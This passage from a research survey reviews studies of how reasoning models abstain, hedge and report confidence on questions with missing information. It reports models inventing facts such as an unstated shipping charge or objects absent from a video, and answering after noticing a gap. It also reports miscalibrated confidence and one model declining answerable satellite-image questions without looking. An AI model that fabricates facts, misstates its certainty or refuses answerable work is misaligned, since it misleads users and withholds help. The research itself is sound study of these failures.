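The AbstentionBench judge normally read only the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave it the reasoning traces, it found more expressions of uncertainty, yet the final answers remained definite. This is their most important result on how stated uncertainty relates to final answers, but it doesn't show how often a model recognised which fact was missing.

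### Invented facts and unfinished answers

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked more closely at what models do when they fail to abstain. They tested five open reasoning models on maths problems that lacked key information or had another flaw. Three of the models were small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the other two were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The researchers instructed the models to add no assumptions and to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Each reply could be up to 10,000 tokens long.

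The researchers sorted the replies into three types, including correct abstentions and what they call hallucinated answers, in which the model made up the missing information and solved the completed problem. One such problem was about how much a buyer would save by buying an appliance through a television advertisement. The model's trace listed three payments of $29.98 "plus a one-time shipping and handling charge of $9.99", although the problem never mentioned the $9.99 figure. Its final answer was 6.

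In the part of that trace that Liu and colleagues print, the model expresses no doubt and states an invented charge as though the problem had supplied it. In the payphone example, however, the model typically writes that the first rate is missing and then assumes one anyway.

Liu and colleagues call the remaining type cognitive fixation, in which the model reaches the token limit without an answer. One problem asked for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining the operation ⊗. The model repeatedly started over with "Wait, but the problem says". Its output mentioned that information might be missing, and soon afterwards that the operation might be associative, which would make the difference zero.

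Unfinished replies were more common than invented answers. On a test set of 284 flawed problems, the weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstained on 16.9%, invented an answer on 27.8% and never finished on 55.3%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 47.2%, 16.6% and 36.3%. In both models, about two-thirds of the failures to abstain were unfinished replies, which gave the user no answer.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

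Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the flaw and answer anyway. Testing this requires measuring recognition separately from abstention, as Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. A language model read each reasoning trace and recorded whether the model being tested had identified missing information. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified it on 45.3% of the questions and abstained on 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified it on 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Each model abstained in only about 40% of the cases where it had noticed that information was missing.

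Out of every 100 questions, the Qwen model abstained on 21, identified the missing information but did not abstain on 32, and showed no sign of identifying it on 47. That last group made up most of the failures to abstain. These figures assume that the model had identified the gap whenever it abstained, which was true of all 200 abstentions that human annotators checked.

Li and Gu, who also worked on that study, found a different balance of errors in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Nearly four-fifths of its traces mentioned the problem, but 42.7% of those still gave an unsupported answer, which is about a third of all the unanswerable questions. Only about a fifth of the traces didn't mention the flaw. The two studies used different questions and definitions. Across the three models, the share of all questions where a model mentioned the gap but answered anyway was similar, at 27% to 34%, while the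 share where it never mentioned the gap varied more.

The two models that Gu and colleagues tested abstained much more often when the prompt told them to check first that they had all the necessary information. With that instruction, both abstained in more than 90% of the cases where they noticed a gap, so they were evidently able to act on what they had written. Without it, they may have been following the usual convention that a maths problem has an answer. But such an instruction isn't always enough. The models that Liu and colleagues tested had a similar one from the start, and the weakest still abstained on only 16.9% of the problems.

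Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed replies to test whether the model had recognized that the question was unanswerable. They stopped the unfinished traces wherever the model had written "wait", and the traces with invented facts at paragraph breaks, then asked for an answer. The model correctly abstained at such a stop in more than half of the unfinished cases and a notable share of those with invented facts. When asked to explain why the question was unanswerable, it did so correctly in a high proportion of both kinds of failure.

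These stops are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. In a long trace with many stops, the model has many chances to write "I don't know". Asking the model why a question is unanswerable also gives away that it is unanswerable. A fair control would be to make the same request about complete questions and count how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there.

Such false alarms may have occurred in one of their later experiments. Whenever the weakest model wrote "I don't know" at a stop, the researchers inserted a warning that the question might lack information. With the warning, the model correctly abstained more often, but its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 61.9% to 58.1%.

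Counting words of doubt in a trace as abstention lowered s1.1's precision on AbstentionBench, because such words can also be false alarms. The judges in the newer studies used more specific criteria. Li and Gu's judge counted a trace only if it explicitly identified a missing premise, an ambiguity or an inconsistency, and ignored mere hesitation.

Token-probability confidence gives another reason for caution about the word "knowingly". At the stops, Liu and colleagues measured confidence in "I don't know" as

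C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability of one token of the answer. Confidence was lower in both kinds of failure than in correct abstentions. The formula can also make a hesitant answer look fairly confident. Suppose the phrase takes four tokens and the model is certain of every token after the first. A score of 0.80 then means that the first token had a probability of 0.80⁴, or about 0.41.

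Liu and colleagues interpret the lower confidence as a sign that the model recognizes the flaw in the question, but too weakly to stop it from answering. The lower confidence fits equally well with real uncertainty about whether the question is flawed. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a 40% chance and a numerical answer a 60% chance. If it gives the number, it is choosing the answer it considers more likely, not ignoring what it knows, even though the number may be worthless.

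### What the activations add

A probe can test whether a model's activations distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, without relying on what the model writes. Liu and colleagues trained such probes on activations from different points in the reasoning trace. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, ending above 80% for most of the models. But the activations also reflect the text the model has already written, so if it has just written that a value is missing, the probe may be detecting that sentence.

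Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, avoid this difficulty by measuring activations before the model writes anything. They use questions with no valid answer, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated impossible maths and code questions from answerable ones. Steering along this direction made the models point out the impossibility more or less often, depending on the sign and strength of the steering, while steering along random directions did not. So the information was present and could influence the answer, but this doesn't show that the models used it in ordinary replies.

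When Liu and colleagues' own probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, they inserted the warning, which also forbade guessing, and encouraged the model to finish early. Abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3-14B, the strongest of the five. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one or two percentage points in these two models.

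Most of the new abstentions seem to have been justified. In the weakest model, the share of flawed problems with a correct explanation rose from 14.4% to 53.2%. This doesn't prove that the model recognised the flaws unaided, because the warning gave it the prediction of a probe trained on labelled examples to identify unanswerable problems.

Ending the reasoning trace early without the warning left fewer replies unfinished and produced more abstentions. But it also raised the share of invented answers in Qwen3-8B from 16.6% to 30.3%.

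A training experiment by Li and Gu more clearly separates a model's recognition of unanswerable questions from its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B for ten steps on the payphone question alone, steering it towards the replies it gave when told that it could abstain. The rate at which it named a flaw and then gave an unsupported answer fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. Meanwhile, the average AUROC of probes for unanswerable questions barely changed, from 0.957 to 0.955.

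Training on the same payphone question with the missing rate restored did not increase abstention. The model evidently learned to act differently when a fact was missing, but its internal signal did not measurably improve. It also declined 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none.

These results support the claim that networks often contain a usable signal that something is missing, but that this signal has too little influence on their default behaviour. This is a narrower claim than saying that the model "knows" something is missing. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports a possible mechanism in ordinary, instruction-tuned models: components that favour abstaining act later in the network than those that favour answering, and often fail to reverse their effect.

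### Missing evidence in videos

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) removed visual evidence instead of text in *TRAPSBench*. They used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of items. In each pair, one question can be answered from the video and the other can't. In some unanswerable items, a wall hides the outcome. In others, the video ends before the outcome is settled, for example while dice are still tumbling. The rest keep the full video, but the question can't be answered from it, for example because it is about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

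Their score rewards models for answering and abstaining in the right places:

score = accuracy × max(0, appropriate abstention − false abstention)

Accuracy and false abstention are measured on the answerable items, and appropriate abstention on the unanswerable ones. A model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that never abstains. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of the 16 models tested. It answered 63.4% of the answerable items correctly and wrongly abstained on 1.5% of them, and it abstained on 49.4% of the unanswerable items. Those averages give 0.634 × (0.494 − 0.015), or about 0.30. The published score is slightly lower, at 0.292, because it is an average over four datasets. GPT-5 Pro was more accurate, at 72%, but scored only 0.126 because it abstained on just 18% of the unanswerable items.

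Instructing models to write "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient helped here too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's appropriate abstention rose from 30% to 83%, while its false abstention rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Models were also about four times as likely to notice a flawed question as to notice missing visual evidence.

The researchers then examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% of these answers described things that weren't in the video. In the models that write reasoning traces, 17% to 24% of the traces contained a doubt that the final answer left out. So most of the invented observations came with no written doubt for the model to act on.

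Models that expressed doubt in writing more often didn't always abstain more often, either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt most often, at 24%, but abstained on 29% of unanswerable items, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. By contrast, turning on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash raised abstention by 4 to 13 points. The effect of reasoning on abstention seems to depend on how developers trained the model to reason.

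Probes on a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model could partly distinguish the two kinds of item. The researchers trained each probe on one type of missing evidence and tested it on another, which makes it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting a wall. AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, depending on the types. The results were similar when they used only items on which the model had given an unsupported answer. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer for each test after seeing the results.

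They also steered the model towards the "missing evidence" direction on answerable videos. Abstention rose from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt. Steering LLaVA-Video-7B, however, raised abstention to about 50% under both prompts.

### Newer models

Results for some frontier models have changed since 2025, though unevenly. *TIAR* (2026) ran parts of AbstentionBench on three of these models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on every unanswerable question in a test of social bias, but on only 62.3% of maths word problems with missing facts. The table takes the other two models' maths scores from the copy in Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*.

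In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) removed or altered the evidence for questions about images. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on satellite imagery and included 12 questions that the evidence can't settle. The models attempted each one three times.

| Source | Unanswerable items | Share on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Wizwand, from *TIAR* | Maths problems with missing facts | GPT-5.2 67.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 62.3%, Gemini 3 62.3% |
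| Madhusudhan and colleagues | Questions about images, standard prompt | GPT-5 4.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.2% |
| Pramono and colleagues | Questions about videos, standard prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%, GPT-5 Pro 18% |
| *EarthRecord* | Questions about satellite images | GPT-6.1 Sol 100%, Claude Opus 5.5 97%, Gemini 3 Flash 14% |

The tests differ too much for the rows to show a trend. The maths percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 53 unanswerable questions. GPT-5.2 would then have abstained on 36 of them and the other models on 33 each, a difference too small to mean much.

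Still, the near-perfect results on satellite images show that not all late-2026 models fail to abstain. Ten models in that test each abstained in at least 30 of 36 attempts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found a more modest improvement on tasks that an agent should decline, with average scores of 33.0% for GPT-4o, 52.5% for GPT-5.5 and 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some of the new models have become too cautious. On answerable *EarthRecord* questions that asked models to recognise something, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of attempts, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions all three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Opus 5.5 abstained in only 4.2% of its attempts at recognition questions, so a model can abstain often when evidence is missing without abstaining often on answerable questions.

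The image questions provide a small test of whether stating doubt changes the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning left abstention at 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.8% for GPT-5. Asking for a confidence score from 1 to 5 along with the answer raised abstention to 26.6% and 39.0%. Warning the models about the consequences of a wrong answer, covered in a later section, raised it to 41.7% and 37.2%. The request for a score may have worked just by bringing up the possibility of being unsure, so the increase doesn't show that the models used their scores to decide whether to answer.

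Language-model judges may also make newer models look safer than they are. Afrasyab tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the shortened medical conversations. Four language models judged a sample of 50 replies, and their estimates of the share that handled the missing information appropriately ranged from 66% to 84%. Two independent clinicians' estimates were 52% and 70%.

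None of these studies compares a closed frontier model with a version that had no reasoning training, so it is unknown whether the 24% drop reported in 2025 persists in closed frontier models.

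## Comparisons of a model's words of doubt with its own probabilities

Doubt is clearly justified when a question lacks a needed fact. For most questions there is no such check, and a hedge such as "perhaps" could reflect real uncertainty or just a habit of style. To find out whether hedges carry information, researchers compare them with two things.

A model's words of doubt can be compared with its own confidence or with its accuracy. Researchers estimate confidence from the model's probabilities or from what it writes when asked again, and they call wording that matches this confidence faithful. A hedge is informative about accuracy if answers that contain it are wrong more often than answers that don't.

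An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a logbook belongs in the passenger cabin, Emily moves it to the cockpit dashboard, and the model is asked where Charles would look for it. The expected answer is the cabin, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, chose the dashboard. When the researchers had it rewrite each step of its reasoning ten times, every new version agreed with the original. A flat "Charles would look on the dashboard" would therefore have been faithful to the model's confidence, but would not have warned readers that the answer might be wrong. QwQ's actual wording was slightly tentative, so it was less faithful to the model's confidence but more appropriate for a wrong answer.

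### Three estimates of one model's confidence

Nobody can observe a model's confidence directly, so Gani and colleagues estimate it in three ways. Each method gives every step of a reasoning trace a score from 0 to 1.

DeepConf uses the probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens:

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₅) / 5

C is high when one candidate dominates, because the other four then have tiny probabilities. The researchers average C over the tokens in a step, divide by 8 and cap the result at 1. They chose 8 because it suited the range of values in early experiments. If the top candidate has a probability of 0.99 and the other four have 0.0025 each, C is about 4.8 and the DeepConf score is 0.60, so the score is not the top candidate's probability.

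RCC also starts from token probabilities, but it uses the model's activations to link each step to the one before. The new running score is a weighted average, with 40% of the weight on the step's own score and 60% on the previous running score, so a low-scoring early step lowers later scores. For example, if the running score is 0.5 and the next step scores 1, the new running score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

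The last method is resampling. The model writes a step ten times from the same question and earlier steps, and a small language model counts how many versions are consistent with the original. An assumption already in the trace can make later steps look certain, as with the dog's prednisone dose. A step such as "I'm not sure about this" can also get a high score if the model writes much the same thing each time.

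These methods can disagree about a single trace. In one legal question, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier decision. It correctly answered no, but wrote on the way that it was uncertain. Another language model rated the decisiveness of the wording at 0.565 on average, where 1 is fully assertive. The faithfulness of a step is

F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is its decisiveness and C its estimated confidence. Averaging F over the steps gives the trace's score.

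| Estimate | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.747 |
| Resampling | 0.880 | 0.615 |

The same words of doubt look fairly faithful or rather unfaithful depending on how the model's confidence is estimated. Resampling produced a high confidence estimate because the reasoning was easy to reproduce, even though the wording was cautious.

Another weakness of token probabilities as a standard is that high confidence near the end of a reasoning trace may mostly reflect how much the model has already written. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* tracked these probabilities through Qwen 2.5's solutions to school maths problems. Uncertainty fell as the traces went on, and it fell similarly for right and wrong answers, with a clear difference only in some parts.

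### How closely the words match

Gani and colleagues tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025 on competition maths, expert-level science and general questions, legal questions and short mysteries. Their main results cover QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Faithfulness averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the model and the estimate.

A model can score higher than this even when its wording is unrelated to its confidence. Suppose its wording always has a decisiveness of 0.7, while its confidence ranges evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. The average gap between the two is 0.1, so the faithfulness score is 0.9.

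Rank correlations are more revealing because they measure whether the wording becomes more decisive as confidence rises. A value of 1 means that wording and confidence rank the steps in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for RCC and 0.16 for resampling. So hedges carry some information about the probabilities of nearby tokens, but little about whether the model would write the same step again. Even the correlation with DeepConf may be partly superficial, because a hedge can take many forms ("maybe", "perhaps", "I think"), which spreads probability across several tokens at that point whether or not the claim is in doubt.

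The wording also changed little with difficulty. QwQ-32B answered 86.9% of the competition maths problems correctly and 11.2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. Its average decisiveness fell only from 0.753 on the maths problems to 0.545 on the exam.

Training a model to reason changed its wording more than its confidence. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while RCC and DeepConf confidence both rose by about 0.05. For Qwen2.5-7B, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58. RCC barely changed, but DeepConf fell from 0.91 to 0.82, so some of the added caution may have faithfully reflected lower confidence.

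Prompts that asked for honest expressions of confidence made the two main models more accurate on average, but left faithfulness almost unchanged.

The instructions for rating decisiveness give "not enough information" the maximum score, so a model that firmly declines to answer counts as fully decisive. These results are therefore about hedged statements and don't measure whether models abstain when they should.

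### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. If it always used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a user who knew that could translate the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They prompted the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

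The model answered the whole question again several times, and its estimated confidence in a sentence from the original answer was the share of new answers that did not contradict that sentence. The meaning of a hedge is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If "probably" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, it means 0.8 for that model on that dataset.

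These meanings applied fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16. On other datasets the errors were 0.12 to 0.29, and GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error on other datasets, mainly because its hedges all meant nearly the same high level of confidence, so users could learn little from them.

The order of the hedges was more stable, but for most models this depended on counting the absence of a hedge as a hedge of its own, as Liu and Cohan did. With it included, the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it didn't fall for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether they hedge at all gives much more dependable information than whether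 they choose "likely" or "possibly".

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, had asked a similar question, using accuracy to measure what a model's expressions of confidence meant. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o described itself as "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 of those times, or 64.5%. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 79%.

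Across seven models and seven datasets, the accuracy of answers given with a particular hedge on one dataset did not reliably predict their accuracy on another. Treating the hedges as percentages gave an average calibration error of 8.2 points within a dataset and 17.7 points on a different one, compared with 16.6 points when the models were asked for a number. Answers with the same hedge were more accurate on datasets where the model was more accurate overall, so "fairly certain" answers were correct less often on harder questions.

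Liu, Zong and colleagues also found little stability in the order of hedges, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. The gap between this and Liu and Cohan's figures is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 prompt required a hedge in every answer and so allowed little contrast between hedging and not hedging. Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies tested, had a correlation of 0.11 in the earlier one. In the later one, its correlation was 0.46 with unhedged sentences and 0.18 without them.

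Both studies found that a model's different hedges had similar meanings. In the 2025 study, this is partly because three of the seven datasets had only yes-or-no questions, on which even answers marked with a hedge reserved for pure guesses would be right about half the time.

### Whether doubt predicts mistakes

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared the doubt expressed in whole reasoning traces with accuracy. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to classify whether each trace expressed doubt, ambiguity or confusion. Depending on the benchmark, 25% to 85% of traces from reasoning models did, compared with 4% to 28% of traces from ordinary models.

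Traces that expressed doubt were less likely to end in a correct answer, by 13.9 percentage points for text models and 16.1 for models that also take images. Doubt is therefore a weak warning sign, but the difference could arise only because hard questions produce both more doubt and more mistakes.

To test whether doubt indicates a hard problem or a wrong attempt, the researchers had Qwen3-4B solve each of 250 maths problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. In the model's reasoning mode, the accuracy of attempts with and without doubt differed by only 0.6 points. In the ordinary version, attempts with doubt were 9.4 points less accurate. In reasoning mode, doubt seems to have indicated that a problem was hard, but not which attempts at it were wrong.

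Text models were right 99.6% of the time when their certainty suited the strength of their reasoning, and 20.0% of the time when it did not. This is the paper's most striking positive result, but it needs caution because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it judged whether the certainty was suitable. That made it easy to label a model overconfident when its answer was wrong.

Doubt may be more informative when it concerns a single fact. Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, split the reasoning behind biographies into individual facts and labelled how certain the model was of each. Facts the model was highly certain of were more likely to appear in the biography and to be correct. Xu describes these results as preliminary. They don't contradict the maths result, since a trace can contain doubt about one date and be reliable about everything else.

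### Longer reasoning and reported confidence

Models can also report confidence as a number. Studies disagree about whether longer reasoning makes that number more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found that it does, but *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models become more overconfident as they reason more. The next section covers whether the number predicts a model's decision to answer.

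| Study | Models | Comparison | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Six open reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters | Reasoning models against ordinary counterparts | Trivia and other facts; hard multiple-choice questions |
| Podolak and Verma | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | No reasoning up to several thousand tokens | 270 questions on facts and maths |
| Mei and colleagues | o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Low, medium and high reasoning effort | Five sets, from school science to obscure facts |

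Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published figures for two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to the third decimal, which looks like a copying error. If one of the two models is left out, the result is 27 of 30.

Calibration improved even when accuracy barely changed. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were about equally accurate, at 71.8% and 72.7%, but calibration error was 12.9 points for the original and 4.2 for the distilled version. Podolak and Verma found a similar result on factual questions, where about 220 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy but raised the AUROC of reported confidence from 0.66 to 0.84.

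Mei and colleagues' results are milder than their headline. More effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average across both models and all five sets. But calibration got worse on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions where more effort hardly improved accuracy, and on questions that a model answered wrongly at every effort level.

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are sorted by reported confidence. Every answer in that last group is wrong, so accuracy is zero and the error equals the average confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so both models became surer of these mistakes, though Claude only slightly.

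Podolak and Verma found that after reasoning, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers fell to about 80%, while its confidence in right answers stayed near 95%. But the set of wrong answers also changed, because the model solved some of the questions it had missed when it reasoned longer. If it had been especially overconfident on those questions, the average for the remaining mistakes would be lower even if its confidence in each of them stayed the same.

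The choice of measure also matters, because more reasoning can improve a model's AUROC while worsening its calibration error. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and it reports 60% confidence in all of them. Its calibration error is 10 points and its AUROC is 0.5. After more reasoning, it reports 95% for the right answers and 80% for the wrong ones. The AUROC rises to 1 because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but the calibration error rises to 42.5 points. The new percentages help a user choose which answers to check, but they are more misleading to a user who takes them literally, because every answer rated 80% is wrong.

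Both 2025 studies mainly compare reasoning with little or none, whereas Mei and colleagues compare more reasoning with less. When Yoon and colleagues made their models continue by adding "Wait" to finished reasoning traces, confidence did not reliably improve further. The evidence is consistent with a large gain from reasoning at all and an uncertain gain from reasoning longer. Longer reasoning may also make a model more confident when it doesn't lead to the right answer.

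### What the hedges contribute

Yoon and colleagues also edited traces from the distilled Qwen model to see which parts affected its reported confidence. On trivia questions, removing hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the model's reported confidence, which made it overconfident and increased its calibration error from 4.2 to 10.9 points. The AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837, meaning that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. Accuracy stayed at about 73%, so there is no sign that the hedges improved the answers.

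The results worsened more when the researchers removed changes of direction and kept only the steps that led straight to the final answer. The calibration error rose to 16.1 points and the AUROC fell to 0.734, so considering alternatives apparently matters more than adding words of doubt.

Podolak and Verma make the stronger claim that the model has no usable inner sense of uncertainty until it has written out some alternatives. GPT-4o-mini, reading only the trace, predicted the model's mistakes (AUROC 0.841) about as well as the model's own reported confidence did (0.851). The trace therefore contains enough information to produce such a confidence score, but the network may have had that information before writing the trace. Du and Hu found a signal for impossible questions before their models had written anything.

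Asking a model to criticize its own reasoning can also reveal doubt that its first answer understated. Mei and colleagues describe a model that was asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 from biographical details, with 75% confidence, but the correct answer was 1969. When asked in a new session to find flaws in that reasoning, it lowered its confidence to 20%. Such reviews improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

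### Questions with many solutions

Confidence is harder to interpret when a question has several answers and the model must find them all. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models list every valid course timetable, or every group of numbers from a set that adds up to a target. For example, three groups of the numbers 1 to 5 (5 alone, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3) add up to 5. A model that lists two of them and reports 95% confidence has found only 67% of the solutions, so its confidence is 28 points too high.

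The researchers compared ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o-mini with o4-mini. On the timetables, the average gap was more than 78 points for each ordinary model. Reasoning reduced the gap by at least 18 points. It fell below 10 points for o4-mini but stayed above 56 for the open models. The gaps measure overconfidence accurately only if the models' stated confidence was about the completeness of their lists. If a model's stated confidence was instead about whether the timetables it listed were valid, the gap would overstate its overconfidence.

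Longer traces went with lower confidence here, but Mei and colleagues found the reverse on questions their models kept getting wrong. The difference may be due to the tasks. A longer search for timetables can find solutions the model had missed, which is direct evidence that its list was incomplete, whereas more reasoning about an obscure date may only produce more arguments for the same guess.

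## Experiments in which a model must act on its confidence

A model with well-calibrated confidence could still fail to act on it, for example by answering every question regardless of the penalty for a mistake. To test whether models act on their confidence, researchers let them choose between answering and abstaining, then compare those choices with the models' confidence. Two groups have published seemingly conflicting results, one concluding that models don't use their confidence to decide when to answer and the other that they do.

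### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns nothing. A model with accurate confidence should then answer only if its confidence is at least L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909. A model with a confidence of 0.7 can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points from answering, so it should abstain even though its answer is probably right. The threshold falls to 0.09 for a penalty of 0.1 and rises to 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

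*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule in another form. The prompt includes a threshold τ. A right answer scores 1 − τ and a wrong one scores −τ, so an answer with probability p of being right scores p − τ on average. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. Dividing every score in the penalty version by 1 + L gives these same scores, which makes results at different penalties comparable.

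A model can also be wrong to abstain. One setting in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives 8 points for a right answer to a multiple-choice question and deducts 1 for a wrong one. If refusing earns nothing, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 1/9, or 11%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should answer every question in that setting, even if it can only guess. When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the threshold rises to 89%.

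### Stated penalties in RiskEval

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with a method they call RiskEval. The models included GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode. Each prompt stated the scoring rule, with a penalty between 0.1 and 100, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence, but did not state the threshold. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths).

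The models abstained about as rarely at high penalties as at low ones. A model following the rule would answer almost everything at a penalty of 0.1 and, at 100, only questions it was nearly certain about. The models' reported confidence stayed the same, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. Their confidence also didn't become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

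Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had decided whether to answer or abstain. The program kept an answer if the model's reported confidence reached the threshold and abstained otherwise. The table gives results for six of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Wang and colleagues divided the scores by 1 + L. A model that always abstained would score 0.

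| Model | Average reported confidence | Score with the model's own choices | Score with the rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

At a penalty of 10, a score of −0.688 would be a loss of about 7.6 points per question (0.688 × 11). The rule eliminated almost all of GPT-5-nano's losses, mainly by withholding nearly every answer. The model's average confidence was 0.51, and the lowest threshold in this range is 0.909.

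All ten models scored below zero on HLE with the rule imposed. Abstaining on every question, regardless of confidence, would have scored higher. The HLE scores therefore show how much the models lost by answering, but they are weak evidence that the reported confidence was useful.

The school maths problems provide better evidence. At the same high penalties, the rule raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.019 to 0.030 and GPT-5-mini's from 0.003 to 0.022. Under the rule, eight of the ten models scored above zero and higher than they did with their own choices. The gains look small because, after the division by 1 + L, a right answer is worth at most 0.09 at these penalties. GPT-5-nano's score fell from 0.005 to 0.002. It reported 81% confidence on average but was right about 97% of the time, so the rule withheld many correct answers.

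The penalty made little difference, but the difficulty of the questions may have mattered. At high penalties, GPT-5-nano's choices agreed with the rule on 19% of HLE questions and 0.5% of GPQA questions. Under the rule, the model should have abstained on almost every question in both sets, so it apparently abstained on about a fifth of the HLE questions, which are harder, and almost none of the GPQA questions.

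The wording of the prompt may have discouraged abstention. It offered 0 points for "ABSTAIN" but then told the model to "provide your best answer". It also asked for the answer before the confidence, so a model that didn't reason first would state its confidence too late to affect the answer. A second version told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This changed almost nothing, which weakens the objection, but the second version still asked for a best answer.

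### Four phases with a listed option to abstain

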